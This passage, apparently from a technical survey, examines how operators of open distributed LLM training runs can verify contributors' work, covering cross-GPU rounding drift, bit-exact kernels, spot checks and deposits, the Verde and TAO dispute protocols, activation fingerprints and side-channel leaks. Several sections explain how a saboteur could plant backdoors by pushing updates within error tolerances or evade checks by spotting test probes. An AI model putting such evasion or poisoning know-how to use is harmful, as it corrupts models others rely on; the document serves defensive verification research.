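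The cause of this disagreement is less clear than the example suggests. Badash and colleagues also found that the matrix units in Ada Lovelace, the L40S's generation, have the same structure as Ampere's. Under their model, both cards should return 0 if one instruction handles all four products. The two machines may have run different kernels.

### From last digits to different models

These small differences can grow from one training step to the next. Let *d* be the difference between the weights on two cards. With the simple update rule, it changes roughly as

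$$d_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H)\,d_t + r_t$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, η is the step size, *H* describes how the gradient changes when the weights change, and *r* is the new rounding difference from the current step. The difference shrinks in directions where the loss curves gently upward. It grows where the loss curves downward, or so steeply upward that the update overshoots.

Srivastava and colleagues measured the result on three Nvidia cards: an A40, a Titan XP and an RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50, an image model, and fine-tuned the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Repeated runs on one type of card gave identical weights. Weights from different types of card grew further apart as training went on, even with the same software version, random seed and data order. Models trained on different cards can have similar overall accuracy and still give different answers to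 individual questions.

Lower precision makes the problem worse. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on an AMD MI350X and an Nvidia GB200, using MXFP4, a format that stores 4-bit numbers in blocks of 32 that share a scale. The runs started from the same weights and used the same data, but their losses differed from the first step onward. The median gap was 0.75% on educational web text and 1.19% on code, and the largest gaps were 13% and 20%.

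An operator therefore cannot check a contributor by training the same model on another card and comparing the final weights. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, changes completely if one bit changes, so comparing hashes would reject honest work. A limit on the distance between the two sets of weights would have to be wide enough to allow for honest drift, and a cheater could stay within it. Srivastava and colleagues cite several successful attacks on proof-of-learning, a scheme that compares saved weights in this way.

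The distance is also weak evidence of the cause, as the drift of Ma and colleagues' faulty nodes showed. A large gap after thousands of steps could have started with a defective circuit or with a harmless change in the last digit.

The operator can avoid most of this drift by comparing short pieces of work that start from identical weights. Removing it entirely requires the machines to produce bit-identical results.

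### Fixing the order of operations

RepOps, a library from the company Gensyn, makes different machines perform the same floating-point operations in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as part of a system for settling disputes between machines that return different results.

For a matrix product, each output entry is

$$C_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{ik}B_{kj}$$

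The entries do not depend on one another, so a GPU can calculate many of them at once. Within each entry, RepOps always adds the products in the order *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The GPU therefore has plenty of parallel work when the matrices are large, but much less when they are small.

Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with ordinary PyTorch, both in FP32:

| Task | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
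| Large matrix products | RTX 3090 | 60–70% |
| Training DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Training Llama (1 billion parameters) | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Training Llama (1 billion parameters) | T4, 16 GB | 374% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights in Llama (8 billion parameters) | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

That version worked only in FP32 and on one GPU at a time. It also assumed that the hardware follows IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. Badash and colleagues' tests show that matrix units, which provide most of a modern card's speed, do not follow the standard closely for 16-bit inputs.

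Gensyn has since used RepOps for a complete training run. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the run, which trained a 1.61-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100s. Anyone can repeat any of the 80,957 training steps on a consumer Nvidia card, a CPU or an Apple chip, and should get exactly the same bits.

To achieve this, the team had to fix the order of the sums and also prevent compilers from merging multiplications with additions. Apple GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, so RepOps does the same on every machine. Random numbers come from a formula that depends only on the seed and the position in the sequence, because the manufacturers' own generators give different numbers from the same seed. The team also fixed the order of the training data and the order in which the 48 GPUs combined their gradients.

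Open-1B uses 8-bit integers for most of its matrix multiplications, and the GPU's matrix units add up the products as 32-bit integers. These sums are exact as long as the total fits in 32 bits, so the order of addition does not matter. The run was still 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than ordinary PyTorch in BF16, depending on the number of servers. A reproducible BF16 version was 12.2 times slower on a single server.

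If the slowdown were the same for a larger model, the 20 minutes of computing in each Covenant-72B round would become roughly two hours, and an operator would need several times as many contributors to finish in the same time. Donaghy and colleagues expect to speed up the software, and some of the slowdown may be avoidable. When Yang and colleagues fixed the order of addition in 27 summation kernels on Nvidia data-center cards, 19 ran within 10% of their normal speed. However, the results of those kernels did not have to match results from an Apple chip or an ordinary processor.

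### Recording the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues let each card add numbers in any order, but in 64-bit precision (FP64). After each layer, the card rounds the result to FP32. Differences between cards usually affect only the last few digits of the 64-bit result, so rounding removes them.

Rounding to FP32 can fail to make two cards agree when a result lies almost exactly halfway between two FP32 numbers. One card's result may fall just above the midpoint and round up, while the other's falls just below it and rounds down. The card that does the original training therefore keeps a log that marks each value "up", "down" or "ignore". "Ignore" means the value is so close to an FP32 number that both cards should round to it anyway. An auditor who repeats the work on another card follows the log wherever the two cards would otherwise round differently.

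The method gave identical weights for every pairing of the three cards in both full training runs. It multiplied training time by 1.2 to 1.4 for the trainer and by 1.3 to 1.7 for the auditor. These ratios may not hold on newer gaming cards, because an RTX 4090 performs 64-bit arithmetic at one sixty-fourth of its 32-bit speed.

Storage is a bigger obstacle. For GPT-2, the compressed log took up 18 to 20 megabytes per step of only 512 tokens (8 × 64), or about 39 kilobytes per token. At the same rate, the log for one Covenant-72B upload, which covers nearly 12 million tokens, would take up about 460 gigabytes, and a 72-billion-parameter model produces far more values per token than GPT-2. The auditor had to correct only about 20 values per step, so almost all of the log is unnecessary, but nobody knows in advance which values will need correcting.

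Arun and colleagues object that the method is secure only if the differences between cards stay within the extra digits, which nothing guarantees. A larger version of the earlier example supports their objection. In 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0 while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1, and the results still differ after rounding to FP32. Srivastava and colleagues set their limits from measurements on standard layers, where such extreme cancellation seems to be rare. These measurements are good evidence about honest training, but an attacker could look for inputs that exceed the limits.

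Arun and colleagues also point out that the method rules out the low-precision arithmetic that makes modern training affordable. Their complaint about storage is stronger than they realized. They attribute the 18-megabyte log to the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, but Srivastava and colleagues used a model less than a tenth of that size.

A dishonest trainer could also falsify the log. If *n* values lie close enough to a midpoint, the trainer can pick the most useful of 2ⁿ slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives an attacker little control, because all these models still come from the agreed data and settings, and changing the GPU alters a model much less than changing the data order does. They leave a full analysis to future work.

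### Emulating one GPU on another machine

With Hawkeye, the contributor trains at full speed with the usual kernels, and the checker imitates the contributor's matrix units in software.

To build the imitation, Badash and colleagues first had to discover how the units behave. One probe measures how many digits a unit keeps. It asks for the sum

$$1 - 1 + 2^{-c}$$

and raises *c* until the answer becomes 0. The ones cancel, but while they are in the sum they set its scale, and any term too small for that scale disappears. On Ampere, the smallest term to survive was 2⁻²⁴. Other probes reveal the order of addition, the direction of rounding and the treatment of very small numbers.

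The finished emulator matched the real hardware on every bit of 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices. It adds no work for contributors, but it is very slow for the checker. One product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor. An A100 at its peak 16-bit speed needs less than half a millisecond, so the emulation is about 100,000 times slower. At that rate, emulating the training of an 8.6-billion-parameter model like Pluralis-8B on a single sequence of 4,096 tokens would take about 21 hours. Badash and colleagues suggest that a version for GPUs could be faster, but they have not built one.

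Hawkeye covers the matrix units of three Nvidia generations, including the RTX 4090's but not the RTX 5090's. It does not cover attention as a whole, or how a library divides a large matrix into small ones. Yang and colleagues partly filled the second gap by reconstructing how cuBLAS orders its sums, with a perfect match on the H100 and two newer data-center cards.

The checker also has to know which GPU model did the work, and in an open run the contributor supplies that information. An honest contributor who reports the wrong model would appear to be cheating. Someone who is cheating can try several hardware descriptions until one fits the submitted result.

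### Sums that do not round

CertiSum, the newest of these methods, removes the rounding inside the sums, so the result doesn't depend on the order of addition or the GPU's manufacturer. It works with MXFP4, a format whose 4-bit numbers have so few digits that an ordinary 32-bit running total can often hold their sum exactly.

CertiSum first writes the numbers in a row of *A* and a row of *B* as whole-number multiples, *a* and *b*, of a common unit. The sum of their products is certain to be exact in any order if

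$$\sum_k |a_k b_k| < 2^{24}$$

and the unit itself is neither too large nor too small for FP32. Checking this directly would take as much work as the original product, so CertiSum uses cheaper upper bounds. When none of them can certify a result, it recalculates that result exactly.

In the 200-step test, CertiSum gave identical weights on the AMD and Nvidia cards. With larger inputs, it made training steps on the AMD cards 12% to 61% longer than in ordinary MXFP4 training. That is far less overhead than RepOps adds, but only for runs that use 4-bit numbers. Rhyner and colleagues tested it only on data-center cards, and they expect exact sums to add more overhead with 8-bit numbers.

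### A contributor who quietly lowers the precision

Cheating is hardest to distinguish from honest rounding differences when the cheat is to compute at lower precision. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), who trained 2-billion-parameter models on RTX 5090s, report in *Puro-2B* that Nvidia limits the card's matrix units to half speed when they add up products in 32 bits. A contributor could therefore nearly double the speed of matrix multiplication by adding in 16 bits. In a BF16 run, the contributor would also have to convert the inputs to FP16, because Nvidia's matrix instructions do not offer 16-bit sums for BF16.

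FP16 keeps only 11 significant binary digits. Once a running total reaches 4,096, neighboring FP16 values are 4 apart, so adding 1 has no effect. The relative error of one addition can reach 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.05%, which is 8,192 times the limit in FP32.

The resulting disagreement is a rounding difference, because it comes from a healthy card calculating at lower precision. Whether the contributor has cheated depends on the rules of the run. If the rules require 32-bit sums, the contributor has not done the agreed computation and is taking credit for easier work. If they specify only "BF16", the case for calling this cheating is much weaker. Even "32-bit sums" is not an exact rule. Luo and colleagues note that Hopper's matrix units keep only 22 digits when they add 8-bit products in nominally 32-bit precision. An operator who cares about this should specify the software version and the exact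 matrix instructions.

The training loss would probably not reveal the switch. In Luo and colleagues' tests, replacing BF16 with FP8 in most matrix products raised the loss by only 0.003 to 0.004 and made training a 1.7-billion-parameter model 1.36 times as fast. They designed their FP8 method carefully and kept the sums in 32 bits, so a crude switch to 16-bit sums could do more damage. But if only one of 20 contributors made the switch, averaging would hide much of the effect.

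Recalculating a sample of the work is more promising. If the run uses one of the bit-exact methods, the operator can detect lower precision as soon as it changes a result. Otherwise, the operator can repeat a matrix product with 32-bit sums and count how many outputs differ after rounding to BF16. A different order of addition should change very few of them, while 16-bit sums should change many more. The operator still has to set a limit on how many may differ. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called TAO that sets such limits separately for each type of operation.

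A probe like Hawkeye's could also work. The operator could send a long sum that contains 4,096, then 1, then −4,096, with enough zeros between them that separate instructions handle the three numbers. The result is 1 if the GPU keeps a 32-bit running total and 0 if it keeps a 16-bit one. But this input looks nothing like training data, so a dishonest owner could recognize it and switch to 32-bit sums for the test. Randomly chosen pieces of real training work are much harder to recognize as a test.

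Speed is weaker evidence. According to Luo and colleagues, an RTX 5090 can perform at most 209.5 trillion BF16 operations per second with 32-bit sums. A contributor who exceeds that rate is using lower precision or a second card, but a lower rate doesn't rule out either.

The operator also needs to see results soon after the rounding. In a run like Pluralis-8B, a checker with the same weights could compare the returned activations directly. A Covenant-72B upload contains only a compressed total for 30 steps, and ordinary drift between honest participants' cards over those steps could easily hide the lower precision.

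## Checking a contributor's work by recomputing it

An operator can check a contributor's training step by repeating it on a trusted machine with the same weights and data, without relying on anything the contributor's software reports. Repeating every step would take as much computing as the training run itself, and an operator with that much trusted hardware would have little need for contributors. Practical schemes therefore recompute a random sample of steps, recompute only disputed steps, or use a check that takes less computing than the original work.

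### Spot checks

Suppose the operator recomputes a randomly chosen share *q* of the steps. Each false step escapes with probability 1 − *q*, so the chance of catching at least one of *k* false steps is

$$P = 1-(1-q)^k$$

| False steps | 1% of steps checked | 5% checked | 10% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

Spot checks work well against a contributor who habitually skips work. They are weak against a saboteur who needs only one false step, because catching that step with 95% probability requires recomputing 95% of the run. They are also slow to find a card with a rare fault. If the card errs in 1% of its steps and the operator checks 1%, the operator checks a faulty step about once in 10,000 steps.

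The contributor must not know in advance which steps the operator will check. Usually, the contributor first sends a hash of every result, and the operator then chooses which steps to check. The contributor can't swap in a correct result afterwards because its hash would not match. The operator also has to choose the steps at random. According to Arun and colleagues, proof-of-learning rechecks the stretches of training with the largest weight changes, so a cheat who knows that rule can avoid being checked by keeping the false changes small.

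The checker also needs the exact starting point, which for a Covenant-72B upload includes the shared weights, the assigned text, the contributor's buffer of unsent values, and any optimizer state kept from earlier rounds. A dishonest contributor could invent a buffer that makes a false upload look right, so contributors would have to commit to their buffer and optimizer state at the end of every round. Recomputing one upload would take about 20 minutes on a machine like the contributor's, with eight B200s.

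### How large a deposit has to be

Catching a contributor who cheats achieves little if they can register again under another name, so some schemes require a deposit that contributors forfeit after a failed check.

Let *R* be the payment for a piece of work, *C* the cost of doing it honestly and *C′* the cost of faking it. Let *p* be the probability that the operator catches a fake, ε the probability that honest work leads to a penalty, and *D* the deposit. The expected profits are

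$$\text{honest: } R - C - \varepsilon D \qquad\qquad \text{fake: } R - C' - pD$$

Honest work pays better when

$$D > \frac{C-C'}{p-\varepsilon}$$

Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, derive this condition for their checking system. If faking a step saves one cent and the operator checks 1% of steps with no false alarms, the deposit must exceed one dollar. False alarms raise the required deposit. If honest work led to penalties as often as fake work, no deposit would be large enough.

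One dollar is enough only if each check finishes before the next step begins. Suppose a contributor can fake 100 steps before any check finishes, and can lose the deposit only once. Faking them saves a dollar and the chance of getting caught is 63%, so the deposit has to exceed $1.58. For 1,000 steps, it has to exceed about $10. Slow checks therefore require larger deposits, which keep out some of the home users an open run is meant to attract.

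Yao and colleagues let anyone challenge a result and pay successful challengers from the contributor's forfeited deposit. But recomputing honest work earns nothing, so few people will bother to check if cheating is rare. Their design therefore adds random audits, which users pay for through fees.

Checks and deposits do not deter a saboteur who is willing to lose the deposit. The formula sets the deposit against the computing cost that a cheat saves, but a saboteur weighs it against the value of a ruined or backdoored model. If 1% of steps are checked, a saboteur who submits one false step loses an average of $1 from a $100 deposit. Even if detection were certain, the loss would be only $100, and other machines might already have applied the bad update by then. Yao and colleagues set this case aside by arguing that a carefully targeted attack costs far more than the payment for the task.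 That is a good reason to expect no such attacks from people who want the payment, but a saboteur gains from the compromised model instead.

### Verde: narrowing a dispute to one operation

Verde is for an operator, or "client" in Arun and colleagues' terms, who cannot repeat the training at all. At least two contributors do the same job, and a referee with little computing power steps in only if their results differ. The operator can be the referee. The procedure has five steps:

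1. The operator fixes everything that affects the result, including the starting weights, the order of the data, the optimizer settings and the random seed.
2. Each trainer does the whole job, saves checkpoints (copies of the weights and optimizer state) along the way, and sends a hash of the final one. If the hashes match, the operator accepts the result.
3. If they differ, the trainers send the hashes of their earlier checkpoints. The referee finds the last one on which they agree and the first on which they don't. The trainers rerun that stretch with more frequent checkpoints, and repeat this until a single training step remains.
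4. For that step, each trainer sends a list of hashes that covers the inputs and outputs of every operation, such as a matrix product. The referee checks that the list matches the trainer's earlier commitment, then finds the first entry that differs.
5. The referee settles that one operation. If the trainers name different operations, the model's specification shows which is right. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to a hash that both have already accepted. If they agree on the inputs but not the output, the referee recomputes the operation.

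The search is quick because each round shrinks the disputed stretch. If each round halved it, a run of 60,000 steps, as in Pluralis-8B, would need 16 rounds, since 60,000 lies between 2¹⁵ (32,768) and 2¹⁶ (65,536).

Arun and colleagues use fewer rounds with more checkpoints. Each round involves fewer than 100 hashes, so it is more efficient for the trainers to send them all at once than to search by halving. The number of checkpoints also determines how much work the trainers repeat. With *N* checkpoints per round, the share of the run that they repeat is at most

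$$\frac1N+\frac1{N^2}+\frac1{N^3}+\dots=\frac{1}{N-1}$$

The recomputation covers the entire run when *N* = 2, but only 5.3% of it when *N* = 20, and 60,000 steps then need only four rounds. A larger *N* requires more storage. Twenty copies of an 8-billion-parameter model's weights in FP32 take up 640 gigabytes, and including the Adam optimizer's state triples that.

The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model. Even the largest operation in a typical language model can be split into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

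Verde guarantees the right result if at least one trainer is honest. The honest trainer's record is correct at every point, so any rival record must differ from it somewhere, and the search finds where. If all the trainers are dishonest but disagree, the referee exposes all but one and accepts that one's wrong answer. If they agree on a wrong answer, there is no dispute and nobody checks it. An attacker with several registrations could fill every place on a job, so the operator has to assign jobs at random and hope that most registrations belong to different people. Arun and colleagues also warn about related faults, for example when trainers rent machines in the same data center.

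Recomputing the work at least doubles the computing, because two trainers do everything. Honest trainers must also get results that match bit for bit, which requires something like RepOps. For the one-billion-parameter Llama model, duplicating the work and using RepOps together take about 3.3 times the computing time of one ordinary FP32 run on an A100, and 9.5 times on the older T4. These figures come from real training steps, but on one GPU at a time. An open run would need results to match bit for bit across many machines, as in Open-1B.

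In a run like Covenant-72B, the natural unit of work to check would be one contributor's 30 local steps. Repeatedly halving the range of steps in question would settle a dispute in five rounds. But the operator would have to give the same 12 million tokens to two contributors, so the run would train on half as much text for the same amount of computing.

### TAO: accepting small differences

TAO accepts results that are not bit-for-bit identical, as long as the error in every operation of the model stays within a limit. Yao and colleagues set these limits in two ways.

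One limit comes from theory. When a computer adds *n* numbers in FP32, the result ŝ differs from the true sum *s* by at most about

$$|\hat s-s|\le n\,2^{-24}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i|$$

For 4,096 numbers, the bound is 0.024% of their total size. Real rounding errors partly cancel, so Yao and colleagues mostly use a tighter bound that replaces *n* with 4√*n* and gives 0.0015%. The tighter bound holds with at least 99.93% probability if the errors are independent and average zero.

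The other limit comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran 50 sample inputs through each model and compared every operation's output on an RTX 4090, an RTX 6000, an A100 and an H100. They recorded the whole spread of the differences, from the smallest to the largest, and tripled it as a safety margin. Because the limit uses the whole spread, an attacker can't push every value to the largest error seen. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

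A contributor runs the model at nearly normal speed and posts a hash of the result. During a set period, anyone may repeat the work and challenge a result that falls outside the measured limits. If challenged, the contributor splits the model's operations into consecutive blocks and commits to the inputs and outputs of each. The challenger picks the first block whose output is too far off, and the two repeat the process within that block until one operation is left. If that operation's output is outside the theoretical limit, the contributor loses immediately. Otherwise, a small committee recomputes the operation and votes on whether the output is within the measured limit. The committee needs an honest majority, which is a stronger assumption than Verde's, which is that at least one trainer is honest.

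With halving, disputes took 11 to 13 rounds on the four models tested. During the search, the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computation as one forward pass. Normal operation was 0.3% slower on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model.

### Attacks inside the tolerance

An attacker can add an error to each operation that stays just inside the limit. Yao and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knew the model, the input and all the limits, and who used gradients to find the most damaging combination of small changes. The attacker tried to change the model's answer, or its next token, to a chosen wrong one.

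Under the measured limits, the attack never succeeded in 1,250 attempts per model, even with the limits loosened threefold. The theoretical limits were less secure. With the tighter version, the attack succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B, depending on how unlikely the target token originally was. With the worst-case version, it succeeded in up to 12.6% of attempts on Qwen3-8B and 58.6% on BERT-large, an older language model.

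These results are encouraging for inference, which means running a finished model, but Yao and colleagues didn't test training. An attacker who wants to change one answer during inference has a single forward pass, while an attacker in a training run has thousands of steps and can push the model in the same direction at each one. If rounding errors are random, their total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, while the total of a steady push grows in proportion to the number of steps. After 60,000 steps, a push no larger than the typical rounding error in each step could add up to about 245 times the accumulated rounding error. Later training may undo some of the change, but probably not if the change leaves the ordinary loss alone, as a hidden behavior would.

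Allen and colleagues raise a similar concern about schemes that accept training results when the results are close enough to one another. Two models can have nearly the same weights and still behave differently, so an attacker could look for weights that pass the distance test but give wrong answers to chosen questions. The researchers know of no good measurement of this risk in realistic training.

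Yao and colleagues suggest extending TAO to training by searching first for the earliest bad step and then for the bad operation within it. Finding the step is hard because results from honest contributors' cards diverge over many steps. The challenger would have to start each comparison from the contributor's own saved weights and check steps one by one, which loses most of the benefit of repeatedly halving the search range.

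Precision is another obstacle because the tests used FP32 with standard rounding, whereas most training uses 16-bit matrix units. Badash and colleagues found that these units cut off extra digits, so their errors don't average out to zero. The measured limits could still work if recalibrated for these units and for the backward pass.

False alarms would also matter more. TAO raised none on 1,000 honest inputs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, 60,000 honest training steps could produce 180 disputes.

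### INTELLECT-2: checking generated text

In some kinds of training, contributors don't need to compute gradients. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern et al., 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. The model attempted math and coding problems, and training made it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that succeeded. Strangers' machines generated the attempts, while a trusted cluster computed all the gradients and updated the weights. The strangers' machines still did about 4.5 times as much computing as the cluster.

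Prime Intellect checked the generated text using activation fingerprints, a method from *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). As a contributor's machine generates text, it records the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer, and their positions, every 32 tokens. A compact encoding stores these in 258 bytes. Large values are useful because rounding rarely changes them much, while it can completely change values near zero.

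A trusted checker then runs the finished text through the same model and compares its own activations with the fingerprint. In BF16, the text passes if at most 38 of the 128 values have a different exponent and the remaining digits are close on average. When Ong and colleagues generated text on RTX 4090s or A100s and checked it on either type, at most 20 exponents differed. At least 67 differed when they secretly added an instruction to the prompt, and at least 125 when they used a different model.

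Checking generated text is much faster than generating it. A model generates text one token at a time, and the GPU has to read all the weights from memory for each token. The checker already has the whole text, so it can process all the tokens together. Jaghouar and colleagues estimate that checking is up to 100 times faster. Producing the fingerprints slowed the contributors by only about 1%.

Fingerprints alone would miss a contributor who writes the text with a small model and then runs the large one once at the end to produce valid fingerprints. INTELLECT-2's validators therefore also checked each token's probability under the large model, since text from a smaller model contains too many improbable tokens. They chose the problems by a formula so that contributors could not pick easy ones. They also rejected answers that stopped at an implausible point, because a contributor could save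 computation by cutting answers short.

Some gaps remain. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation, and they expect slight changes to the weights to be hard to detect. The rewards may be a more serious weakness. Contributors' machines ran the generated code and reported the scores, and the published checks require only that a reported score lie within set bounds, so a false 1 in place of a 0 would pass. The operator could close this gap by rescoring the answers on trusted machines, which should take far less computing than generating them.

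The method does not carry over to gradients. A fingerprint covers only the forward pass, so a contributor could run that honestly and then return an altered gradient. A new fingerprint for the backward pass might fix this, but checking would lose its speed advantage because ordinary training already processes all the tokens of a text together. The checker would need about as much computing as the contributor. Runs like Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, in which contributors compute gradients, therefore can't use this shortcut.

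### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a contributor show that a calculation was correct without revealing its private data. Anyone can check the proof in a fraction of a second, without a second trainer or trusted hardware. It would be the ideal check for training if producing the proof took less computation.

Kaizen, an earlier system cited in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), proves complete training steps, but only for small networks. Two other systems limit the work by fine-tuning a small set of added weights while the main model stays fixed. One is described in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025). The other is VeriLoRA, which *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) describes as the first to prove this kind of training. The system in *zkLLMPoT* instead proves how well a finished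 model scores on text that an auditor chooses after the trainer has committed to the weights.

| System | What it proves | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step of VGG-11, a small image model | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step on a 13-billion-parameter model | About 250 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens | 17 to 31 seconds |
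| zkLLMPoT | The score of a finished 13-billion-parameter model | 131 seconds for the main operations |

Liang and colleagues consider current techniques impractical for proving that every backward pass of a large language model was computed correctly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that proofs would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. At that rate, proving one 20-minute round of Covenant-72B would take the same hardware about 19 years.

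The time needed to prove only the final score doesn't depend on the length of the training. But in an open run the operator usually has the finished weights and can measure the score directly, so this kind of proof is more useful to an outsider. A good score also doesn't rule out hidden behavior. In *SoK*, a 2026 overview of verifiable training among parties that keep their data private, Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can find. They conclude that proofs of correct averaging are fairly mature, while proofs of training still take a lot of computation and rarely work for modern models.

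Existing proofs also use exact whole-number arithmetic, so they cover a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a design to avoid both problems. The trainer would commit to intermediate values during the run and later prove randomly chosen pieces of the floating-point calculation. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, not counting making the proofs, and that a working prototype would take about 36 months. They have measured some parts, such as the overhead of making the GPUs' results repeatable, but not the whole system. The design also relies on an auditor's device that records traffic inside a data center. With a home GPU, the device could record only the messages that the contributor chooses to send.

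### An honest owner with a faulty card

If an honest contributor's card makes a rare arithmetic error and the operator recomputes that step, the results will disagree, just as they would if the contributor had cheated. A mismatch could also come from an error on the operator's own card, so the operator should repeat the step on a second trusted machine before acting.

Verde provides some evidence about why a result is wrong. If a trainer used the wrong data or performed a different operation, someone probably changed or misconfigured the program. A wrong output from the right inputs fits a faulty card better, but a saboteur can produce the same pattern by altering only the output. Verde also makes the trainers rerun the disputed stretch. If an intermittent fault doesn't return during the rerun, the card's honest owner gets the correct answer and can't reproduce the hash sent earlier. Arun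 and colleagues treat every trainer who loses a dispute as dishonest.

TAO also penalizes the loser whatever the cause, though it doesn't detect errors within its limits. In INTELLECT-2, one wrong value among the 128 made no difference, but an error that spread through the rest of a text could push the fingerprint over the limit, and the contributor then lost its deposit and its place in the run. Jaghouar and colleagues did protect contributors from being mistaken for cheaters because of a damaged download, by having each machine compare a hash of its downloaded weights with the official one.

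Zero-knowledge proofs would be the fairest to this owner. A wrong calculation should produce a proof that fails, so the owner can check the proof before sending it and discard the bad result.

The operator has to take some money after a failed check, even without proof of intent and even if the contributor then reruns the step and gets the right answer. If the full deposit were returned, a contributor could fake everything and do the real work only when questioned, and the deposit would no longer deter cheating.

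The penalty for a failed check can be small. In the earlier example, faking a step saved one cent, the operator checked 1% of steps, and a penalty of one dollar per failed check removed the profit. A cheat who fakes every step loses a cent per step on average, which cancels the saving. An honest owner whose card errs in 1% of steps fails one check in 10,000 steps and loses a hundredth of a cent per step. That loss is tolerable, and far better for the owner than losing a large deposit at the first failed check.

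A reasonable rule would therefore be for the operator to discard the result, deduct the small penalty from the deposit and suspend the machine until it passes a set of recomputed steps. The operator could take the rest of the deposit in cases that a faulty card is unlikely to explain, such as invented data or errors that repeatedly push the model in one direction. This rule works only if checks are prompt, because a cheat who can fake 1,000 steps before the first check result arrives will find the one-dollar penalty worth paying.

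### Recomputation gives no secrecy

All these methods let the contributor's machine read whatever it works on. Recomputation usually exposes the weights and data to more people, because a second trainer, a challenger or a committee member needs them to repeat the work. Yao and colleagues designed TAO mainly for models whose weights are already public. A zero-knowledge proof can hide the weights from the person who checks it, but the contributor who makes the proof still needs a copy.

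## Leaks and induced errors on a contributor's machine

Contributors can copy the weights from their own machines, because an owner with administrator rights can read any program's memory and files. On a rented server, the hosting company can usually do the same without the contributor knowing.

People often confuse this direct reading with three other risks, which involve different attackers:

| | Attacker | Access needed | What is at risk |
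|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | The owner or a hosting company | Administrator rights or physical control | Everything on the machine |
| Side channel | Another program on the same GPU, or someone nearby | A shared GPU, a probe or an antenna | The model's structure, its outputs, sometimes its weights |
| Fault attack from software | Another program on the machine | Permission to run code on the GPU | The correctness of stored values, sometimes control of the computer |
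| Recovery from messages | Another participant | Gradients or activations that the run sends them anyway | Private training text |

### What other programs and observers can learn

Side channels are useful to someone who cannot read the machine's memory, such as another customer on a shared GPU or a person in the next room, but the owner can read the memory directly and does not need them.

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes a 2020 attack called Leaky DNN, in which a program shares a GPU with its victim and measures delays when the card switches between them. The delays revealed the number and size of the model's layers. The attack is unusual because it targeted a model in training, but in an open run the model's structure is normally public. Another attack in the survey predicted finished models' answers from their running time, which varied because the software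 skipped some multiplications to save time.

Programs can also leave data behind in a GPU's memory. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf recovered a language model's responses from memory that the GPU had not cleared before another program used it. The attack targeted inference and affected some AMD, Apple and Qualcomm GPUs but not Nvidia's.

A chip's power use and the electromagnetic signal it gives off vary slightly with the numbers it is processing. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) used the electromagnetic signal to extract all 288 weights in the first layer of a tiny image-recognition network running on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer board. The researchers held a probe right next to the exposed chip and chose the network's inputs. They needed roughly 100,000 to 300,000 recordings for a typical weight, while an earlier attack, BarraCUDA,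 had needed millions.

Horvath and colleagues also tested an RTX 4090, one of the main cards in Pluralis-8B, while it ran the language model Llama 3.2 1B. Using an antenna instead of a probe, they could detect leakage from a meter away through glass. In one test, changing a single weight altered the signal measurably over 300,000 recordings.

Detecting such a change is much easier than copying a model. The researchers estimate that recovering one 16-bit weight could require testing up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) possibilities, and the attacker would have to repeat this for every weight. They consider this feasible for a small set of fine-tuned weights but describe the long-range work as exploratory.

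Both *Kraken* experiments used inference, where the weights stay fixed, whereas training changes the weights at every update. The machines in a Pluralis-8B stage together processed only 2,048 sequences between updates, so an observer could make at most a few thousand recordings before the weights changed. Because each change is small, an attacker might be able to combine recordings from many updates, but that would be harder than the attack in *Kraken*. An attacker would also have little reason to try it in an open run, where the same person could join and receive the weights legitimately.

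### Flipping bits from another program

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. When a program accesses one row extremely often, cells in nearby rows can lose charge and their bits can flip. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change memory it has no permission to write to.

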